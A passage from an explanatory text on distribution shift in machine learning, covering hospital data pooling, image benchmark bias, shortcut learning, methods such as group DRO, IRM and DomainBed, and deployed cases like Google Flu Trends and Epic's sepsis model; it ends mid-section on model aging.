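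This happens because a network trained on pooled data can use an image's source to help predict disease. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of images are labelled pneumonia, against 1.3% in the NIH collection, so the odds of that label are about 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image. The source is also easy to detect. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray was enough to tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Even networks trained only to recognise a disease produced internal features that identified the hospital almost perfectly, including hospitals not in their training data.

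A model that uses the shortcut should do better on sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and on healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and worse on everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where accuracy fell. The harm tended to be greater when the added hospital had fewer cases of the disease. The effect varied a lot by disease, and adding data from a second hospital almost always improved accuracy for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often reduced it for pneumonia, which is harder to see.

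Whether this counts as a worse model depends on the measure. An X-ray from the hospital with less pneumonia is less likely to show pneumonia, so the shortcut can lower the average error on the pooled patients. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier study of two hospitals in which pooling raised average accuracy. But at the hospital where pneumonia is rare, the model is now more likely to miss it in patients who have it. Setting a different threshold for each hospital might prevent some of these misses, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

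They tried to fix this by discarding healthy images from the hospital where the disease was less common until it was equally common in both. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, and in 33 of those, training on the balanced data also beat training on the single hospital. But where plain pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it throws data away.

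In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested whether a hospital could better predict deaths among its own intensive care patients by adding training data from another hospital. They used the 12 largest hospitals in a US database, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. They measured the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher predicted risk of death than a random survivor. Adding data from hospital 443 raised this probability by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

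To predict which hospitals' data would help, they trained a classifier to tell each pair of hospitals apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. The same method estimates the divergence in the bound. A model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at the other when the distance was greater (correlation −0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the results.

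They then used the score to choose three hospitals to add. For hospital 199, a linear model gave:

| Training data | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The choice of hospitals mattered more here than the amount of data, but the evidence is modest. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, and if 5–10% of patients die, as at most of these hospitals, a test set of 400 contains only 20 to 40 deaths. The result also depended on the model, since adding even the three least similar hospitals slightly helped a neural network at hospital 443. Results for subgroups were erratic. Adding the most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75%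 to 50% at hospital 199, which Shen and colleagues attribute to small samples.

Including the outcomes in the distance score barely changed the correlation, which may reflect a limitation of the score. Its classifier adds up the separate effects of each variable, so it would largely miss a change in how the inputs relate to death, which is what $\lambda$ measures.

### Choosing, weighting and checking a source

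A distance score needs no target labels, so it is a sensible way to shortlist sources. It can't establish that a source is safe to add, because the source with the moved edge would get a perfect score. A few labelled target cases can reveal such a problem, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. The cut-off at 0.3 now misclassifies 25% of target cases, so it has only a 0.3% chance of getting 20 of them all right.

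Those labels can also correct the model, but only if they are given enough weight in training. As under concept drift, 1,000 source examples outweigh 100 target examples unless each target example counts more than ten times as much as a source example. The right weight depends on $\lambda$, which is unknown, so it is practical to hold back some target examples, train with several weights, including zero for the source, and keep the model that does best on the held-back examples. These must come only from the target, because a test on pooled data would favor models that use the hospital shortcut.

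With several sources, it can be better to combine models than data. Redko and colleagues describe a result from 2008 in which each source has a perfect rule, but a fixed average of those rules has a risk of one half on a mixture of the sources. Suppose one hospital sees only sick patients and another sees only healthy ones. The rules "always ill" and "always healthy" are each perfect for their own hospital, but their average is uninformative for any patient. Weighting each rule by how likely its source is to produce the given input solves this problem, because each patient then gets the rule from the hospital that sees such patients. If every rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own source, the weighted combination has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the sources. This method requires a good estimate of each source's input distribution, and the guarantee covers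 only targets that are mixtures of the sources.

More varied sources can help too. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trained add-on networks that adjust the actions of a pretrained robot controller. One of them, trained on two tasks, raised success on those tasks from 18% to 87% but cut it on 18 other tasks from 23% to about 5%. Two other training methods also hurt performance on the other tasks, though one did so much less. With all three methods, as the number of training tasks rose from 2 to 16 to 112, the add-on rescued more of the controller's failures and spoiled fewer of its successes.

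## Image benchmarks and training for unseen conditions, 2011 to 2026

Weighting a source correctly requires some data from the target. Often there is none, as when a company sells a wildlife camera that will be used in forests nobody has photographed. The model then has to work without further training under conditions its makers could not sample. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with images, because many labelled collections exist and they can train a model on one and test it on another.

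### Photographs with a recognisable origin

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a car classifier on each of six photo collections, using 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, and tested each classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one.

| Training collection | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other five |
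|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| Average of all six | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The average score fell by about half when classifiers were tested on collections they weren't trained on. Part of each gap reflects how easy a collection is. For example, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections (33.9) than on ImageNet itself (20.7). But all six collections were supposed to represent the same visual world, and most came from the internet.

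Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to guess which of twelve collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. When they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier picked the right one of five collections 61% of the time. Caltech's cars mostly appeared from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. The images without cars differed too. Car detectors trained on three of the collections scored 16–20% lower when the car-free test images came from all six collections.

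They also estimated how useful training examples from one collection are on another. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one example from the LabelMe collection was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so matching a tenfold increase in PASCAL's 1,250 examples would take about 50,000 from LabelMe. No collection's examples were worth more on another collection than on their own.

### Rebuilding a famous test set

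Those collections had different makers and purposes, so some shift was to be expected. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to avoid any shift in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They made new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They drew candidate images from the original sources and gave human labellers the original instructions.

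Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so chance could account for about one point of the drop there.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. These results count against the obvious explanation for the losses, which was that researchers had overused the old test sets by consulting them for almost ten years when choosing between models. Overuse should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse could still have caused an equal loss in every model, which this comparison would not detect.

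Recht and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To build ImageNet, workers looked at a grid of candidates and picked those that belonged to a given class. The researchers repeated this process to make three test sets, all correctly labelled. On the set whose images workers had picked 93% of the time on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. They scored 3.2 points lower on the 85% set and 11.8 points lower on the 73% set. The main results come from the 73% set because it was closest to the original, whose images workers picked 71% of the time.

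That match was less close than it looked. With ten workers per image, an image that 60% of people would pick gets at least eight votes about one time in six, so a pool with many mediocre candidates yields many that score well by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop probably came from a small difference in image quality that the replication introduced by accident, which also shows how sensitive these scores are to small changes in the images.

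Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the drop was so regular. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

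If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.33 would lower accuracies of 82.9%, 56.5% and 35.1% to 73%, 43% and 24%. The three classifiers' measured accuracies on the new images were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. The same fall roughly fits all three, although they range from the best network of 2018 to a method from before deep learning.

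### Cows, grass and models that tie

Harder images lower accuracy, but a shift can also change which features predict the label. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule that identifies cows by the grass and one that identifies them by their shape both make no mistakes on the training images, or on held-out images from the same source. If half of the animals in the target stand on the other kind of ground, the grass rule is wrong half the time and the shape rule is still perfect. Grass is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in the source but not in the target.

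Real shortcuts can be hard to notice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so a model that relies on tubes misses untreated patients. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that networks trained on ImageNet associate a watermark with the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

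If several rules fit the source equally well, something other than the data determines which one a learner returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem underspecification. In one of their examples, an epidemic, the number of infected people initially grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Growth of 10% a day fits an infection rate of 0.2 and a recovery rate of 0.1 as well as it fits 0.5 and 0.4. Early case numbers therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, although in the standard model the first leads to a peak with 15% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of about 2%.

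D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but their accuracy diverged on tests that changed the conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case with networks trained to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals (the Camelyon17 dataset). Among networks that were 95% accurate on held-out samples from those hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so the held-out scores were not enough to choose which network to deploy.

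### The case for accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues regarded the tumour data as an exception. Their main finding, from more than 3,000 models, was that source accuracy usually predicts target accuracy very well. The bounds on domain adaptation only limit how far apart the two can be. In practice, when Miller and colleagues plotted one against the other on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

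| Source | Target | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt version, CIFAR-10.2 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 53.6% |

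On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks when target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on between 1% and 80% of the data only moved it along the line. If this holds in general, refitting on more source data improves target accuracy by a predictable amount, and developers can focus on source accuracy.

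Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Let the two classes be normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. In the target, multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, add a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. This gives

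$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along any given $\theta$. When $d$ is large, the last term nearly disappears, and every classifier lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has 87.5% target accuracy, and one with 99% source accuracy has 95% target accuracy.

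The derivation assumes that $\Delta$ is unrelated to $\theta$. This assumption fails when the classifier relies on a shortcut, because the shift changes the feature that the classifier uses.

### Where the line turns down

In a hypothetical example, two measurements, shape and background, are equally informative in the source. Each is centred at 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1. In the target, the background's relation to the label reverses.

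| Weight on background, relative to shape | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% |

The classifier with the highest source accuracy does no better than chance in the target. But suppose several classifiers all use a relative weight of 0.5 and differ only in how noisy their measurements are. Doubling the noise lowers source accuracy from 91% to 75% and target accuracy from 67% to 59%, so among these classifiers, target accuracy rises with source accuracy. Whether target accuracy rises or falls with source accuracy depends on how the compared models differ.

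Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that earlier studies compared the wrong models. They took ten networks that differed only in their seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on the tumour data for one to ten passes. For nearly every network, more passes meant slightly higher source accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became obvious when they added thousands of last layers trained to rely on different features. It vanished when they plotted all ten networks together using only the ordinary models retrained for ten passes, which is how earlier studies had mostly compared models.

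Teney and colleagues found that target scores fell as source scores rose on four of five further datasets, including one that involves sorting the abstracts of later scientific papers into 172 subjects. On such datasets, a developer who keeps the model with the best source score will discard the models that do best on the target. The trade-off is not inevitable, however. Teney and colleagues note that methods which build in knowledge of the task beat their best models on both the source and target tumour data.

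Target accuracy can also rise with source accuracy overall while falling on most of the target images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which of up to 4,200 models classified each target image correctly, and searched for sets of images on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Accuracy on the remaining images, about a quarter of the total, must have risen enough to outweigh the decline on that subset.

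A search through that many images could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured it on models that had not been used in the search. It persisted, though more weakly, when those models also had entirely different architectures. The correlation was near zero on the hardest images, so the affected images were not simply the hardest ones. The size of the affected subset varied a lot. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they found a clearly negative correlation on only 250 of 3,929 images.

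Noisy labels can have the same effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used satellite images and coloured digits whose colour was a weak shortcut. With enough wrong labels in the training data, models with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. On the satellite images, the two accuracies rose together again when training stopped before the networks had fitted the noise.

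The size of the shift can't fully explain the differences between cases. Teney and colleagues arrange the cases by size, with rising lines for mild shifts and falling ones for severe shifts, but Miller and colleagues got different results from two kinds of noise of similar strength added to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same covariance as the images, and only 44% when it was equally strong in every direction. It is better to divide the cases by whether the shift reverses or removes a feature that some of the models rely on more than others. The source data can't show this, so anyone who plans to trust the line should check it on labelled target cases, with models that differ in more than architecture.

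### Training for the worst group

A developer who can identify the shortcut can account for it in the training objective. Suppose 45% of the training images show cows on grass, 45% camels on sand, 5% cows on sand and 5% camels on grass. A rule that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel has an error of 10%. If the best rule based on shape has an error of 15% in each group, ordinary training, which minimizes average error, will favor the background rule.

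Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the risk of the group that does worst:

$$\min_h\;\max_{g}\;R_g(h)$$

Here $R_g$ is the risk within group $g$. The grass rule is always wrong about cows on sand, so its worst-group error is 100%. The shape rule's is 15%, which makes it the better rule by this measure. In a version that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed in 2019, the algorithm alternates between scaling each group's weight in proportion to $e^{\eta L_g}$ and improving the model on the weighted data, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size.

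The risk on any mixture of the groups is an average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the worst one. The objective therefore protects against any change in how common the groups are, but it gives no guarantee for a group missing from the training data, such as cows on snow. It also requires a group label for every training image.

Like importance weighting, group DRO has little effect on a network that already fits every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that it helped such networks only when combined with strong regularization or early stopping.

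### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method in 2019. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from several environments, such as different regions or hospitals, but nobody has to name the shortcut. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If $f$ turns an image into features and $w$ turns features into a prediction, the objective is

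$$\min_{f,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ f)\;\text{ for every environment } e.$$

The constraint requires the same $w$ to minimize the risk in each environment separately. This is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the predictions would lower the risk in some environment.

Suppose half the animals in each region are cows and half are camels. An animal's shape, as the network detects it, predicts the correct label 75% of the time in every region. The background predicts it 90% of the time in region one and 80% in region two. Ordinary training on both regions produces a model that relies on the background, which is right 85% of the time overall. In a third region, where the background is right only 10% of the time, the model is also right only 10% of the time.

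IRM does not use the background because no single $w$ is best for it in both of the first two regions. For an animal on grass, the best prediction is a 90% chance of "cow" in region one and 80% in region two. For shape, the best prediction is 75% in both. The resulting model is right 75% of the time in all three regions, which is less accurate than ordinary training in the first two and far more accurate in the third.

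IRM can fail when one more shortcut is added. Suppose the colour of the sky is right 80% of the time in region one and 90% in region two, while the ground is right 90% and 80% of the time, and all the cues err independently. In both regions, ground and sky are then both right in 72% of images, both wrong in 2%, and in conflict in 26%. The number of background cues that point to "cow" therefore has the same relation to the label in both regions, so it meets IRM's test for invariance. A model that follows the two cues when they agree, and shape when they don't, is right 91.5% of the time in both regions, which makes it better than the shape rule by IRM's own criterion. In a third region where each background cue is right 10% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 14.5%.

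Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail in a linear setting unless there are more training environments than shortcut features. With nonlinear features, a model can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on most inputs unlike the training data. Photographs contain many possible shortcuts, and the usual benchmarks supply only a few training environments.

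### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on grass may still have learned to recognise cows. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson keep the features of an ordinary network and refit only its last layer, which sets how much each feature counts. They refit it on equal numbers of images from each group, so grass no longer predicts the label.

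The method reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst of the four groups in Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. For ImageNet networks, retraining took minutes on one graphics processor and made the networks rely less on background and texture.

Last-layer retraining takes much less computation than group DRO, and only the retraining data need group labels. But it also requires someone to know which groups to balance. Removing one shortcut can make a model depend more on another, as *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* describes. Success on one benchmark also transfers poorly to others. In one comparison, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of 200,000 ordinary photographs in varied settings.

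### DomainBed and the replies to it

By 2020 there were many methods for training models to handle unseen conditions, and most papers reported that their method beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The way settings are chosen matters most. IRM, for example, has a penalty whose strength must be set, and a researcher who picks the strength that works best on the target has used data that a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

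The DomainBed test suite compared fourteen methods on seven image benchmarks under the same conditions. In PACS, one of the benchmarks, a model trains on three of four image styles and is tested on the fourth. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the special methods, so most of the gains in earlier papers came from uneven comparisons. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with medical data. Special methods had a significant advantage only when the researchers planted a shortcut so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely. Even then, the special methods did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the shortcut.

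One reply is that the benchmarks test the wrong thing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. When those conditions hold, accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between models' accuracy before and after a shift, disappears. Most popular benchmarks do show this correlation, so on this argument they don't penalise the behaviour that domain generalization methods are meant to prevent. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism of WILDS, a suite of ten datasets with real shifts, such as new hospitals and later satellite images. The test images in WILDS are new, but they don't reverse the shortcuts in the training data.

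This reply explains the tie but doesn't overturn DomainBed's practical lesson. If future data will differ from past data in the way it does in these benchmarks, there is little reason to give up ordinary training. The special methods matter when a shortcut may reverse, and a benchmark for that case should include such a reversal. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for outside events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

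Another reply, from Teney and colleagues, is that many studies keep only the settings with the highest source accuracy. If the models that do best on the target data have lower source accuracy, such studies discard them before the comparison starts. But without target labels, researchers can't tell which models with lower source accuracy to keep.

Newer methods have since moved ahead on some of the old benchmarks. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these accuracies on PACS:

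| Method | Average of four styles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| CORAL (matches the features' covariance across sources) | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| SAGM (seeks solutions that small weight changes barely affect) | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| GMoE (sends parts of an image to different sub-networks) | 87.3% | 76.7% |

The older methods still fail to beat ordinary training. GMoE leads by 3.5 points on average but not on sketches, and some of its lead may come from its network architecture rather than any method for handling shift. SAGM leads on sketches, but that lead is doubtful because its score there has an uncertainty of 3.2 points.

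*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes large remaining gaps between source and target accuracy on WILDS, even for methods that excel on artificial shifts. In their October 2025 paper, Salaudeen and colleagues cite several studies that found no special method consistently better than ordinary training on either DomainBed or WILDS. Later suites mostly widen the range of conditions. NICO++ measured how much covariate and concept shift each benchmark contains and found that the older ones covered only a narrow range. The 2026 study's suite compares nine methods on data that combine types of input, and also tests them with corrupted or missing inputs.

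### Broad pre-training

Most of these methods try to extract a better rule from the same narrow source data. The alternative is to start with a model already trained on a much wider range of images. Researchers measure the benefit as effective robustness, which is the model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. This separates robustness to the shift from higher accuracy in general. For example, the line predicts that a classifier with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet test will get about 69.5% on the rebuilt one, so a classifier that gets 75% instead has an effective robustness of 5.5 points.

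Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy on both source and target, but often only moved models up the same line, as with CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. With the wildlife cameras, pre-trained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows animals from many angles missing from the camera data, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead. This fits their formula, in which a model can rise above the line only if its extra data contain information about the shift.

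Robustness also depends on how people use the pre-trained model. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the line predicts. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the internet, was slightly above the line when used the same way. Fine-tuning, or further training on the source data, tends to remove this advantage. Miller and colleagues cite a parallel study in which models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness.

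A larger pre-training set does not by itself make a model robust. Teney and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP owes its robustness to the variety of its training data, not its quantity. Adding more images of cows does not remove the shortcut of relying on grass if the cows in the new images also stand mostly on grass. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* found that large pre-trained models relied on ImageNet's watermark too.

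Pre-training also makes it unclear what counts as an unseen condition. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how distinct the test domains in standard benchmarks are for a pre-trained model and found them poorly separated. CLIP does well on them without any training on the task, possibly because its pre-training data contained the same images or similar ones. The paper therefore fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a broader set of datasets with larger visual differences and different classes, which proved much harder. A sketch of a dog is a familiar kind of input for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so a high score on PACS is weak evidence of how well the model will handle unfamiliar kinds.

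## Models in use, from Google Flu Trends to language models

Researchers usually know how a benchmark's test data differ from the training data. When a deployed model fails, several causes may be acting together, and someone has to work out afterwards which ones were responsible.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search activity to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this share, but typically with a two-week delay. To build the model, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 past CDC figures and kept 45.

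Even with 1,152 flu figures, choosing from 50 million search terms carried the risk described by the counting arguments, that an unrelated term would fit by chance. The figures were not independent, because each week's figure is close to the last and flu rises every winter, so the record was closer to a few repetitions of one curve. The best of 50 million unrelated terms would reach a correlation of only about 0.16 with 1,152 independent figures, but about 0.8 with 30. Any search that is popular in winter fits such a record well, and the engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball by hand. In 2009 the H1N1 flu spread outside the usual season, and the model missed it completely, probably because it had partly learned to detect winter, which was hard to distinguish from flu in the earlier data.

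Google updated the model that year and then left it alone until late 2013. Its later failure was different. From August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the CDC's. A forecast from the CDC's own old figures did better:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
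|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Earlier CDC figures, adjusted for the season | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the overestimates than news coverage, which was commonly blamed for frightening healthy people into searching for flu. News coverage might explain one bad season, but not two years of overestimates. In June 2011, two months before the long run of overestimates began, Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms. By February 2012 it was also showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead people without flu to make flu-related searches, so that the same number of searches corresponded to fewer cases. That would be a concept shift caused by Google itself. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold,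 rose and fell with the model's errors, which fits this explanation. The evidence remains circumstantial because Google never published the 45 terms.

Each week's error was also easy to predict from the previous week's. The last row of the table suggests that regular recalibration against the latest CDC figures would have removed much of the problem.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

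Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' sepsis risk every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported a ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

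In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

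Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels for what looks like a model's failure to transfer to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Scored this way, a model gets credit for a high score even after a doctor has begun treatment.

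Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital by changing which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

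The model and the hospital are the same in every row, so a difference between hospitals cannot explain the drop. Much of the apparent accuracy came from predictions made too late to be useful. But the last figure may understate the model's accuracy, because Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score before the cut-off time. A patient with sepsis often had only a few hours to reach a high score, while many other patients had days.

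An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Both findings could be true, since ranking accuracy doesn't measure what a hospital does with an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside estimates of the first version's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.83. The studies also used different patients, definitions and cut-off times, so that range doesn't show how much the model's accuracy varied between hospitals.

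### Refitting the sepsis model locally

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, built from decision trees, that each hospital system can refit on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, with a ranking accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

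The improvement can't be credited to local refitting alone, because the type of model had also changed. All four health systems refitted the model before using it, so nobody could compare it with an unrefitted copy. Even after refitting, the sites needed very different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or raise many needless alarms. Even when each site used its own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

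The alerts may also have affected the labels. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. A false alarm could therefore lead to orders that help make it look correct. Staff saw only the new version's alerts during the study, while the old version ran in the background, so any such effect would have favoured the new one. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level, which suggests that the effect was small.

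A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023, then silently recorded its scores for 198,494 visits in 2024. Ranking accuracy was 0.89 by Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, and 0.85 and 0.94 by two others. It did not decline noticeably over the five and a half months of the study. The 0.89 did not change when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, so the second version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. Accuracy fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected.

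The ranking accuracy of 0.89 also depends on which patients were in the study. About two thirds went home from the emergency department, and the disease was easy to rule out in nearly all of them. Among patients admitted to hospital, ranking accuracy was 0.75. A hospital that started scoring only its admitted patients would therefore see a large drop in accuracy, even with no change in the model or the disease.

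### How ordinary models age

Single cases can't show how common such declines are. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test with four standard methods: ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. They applied each method to 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares. For each of the 128 pairs of method and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, froze it and measured its error at a random later time. They then divided this error by the error at the time of training.

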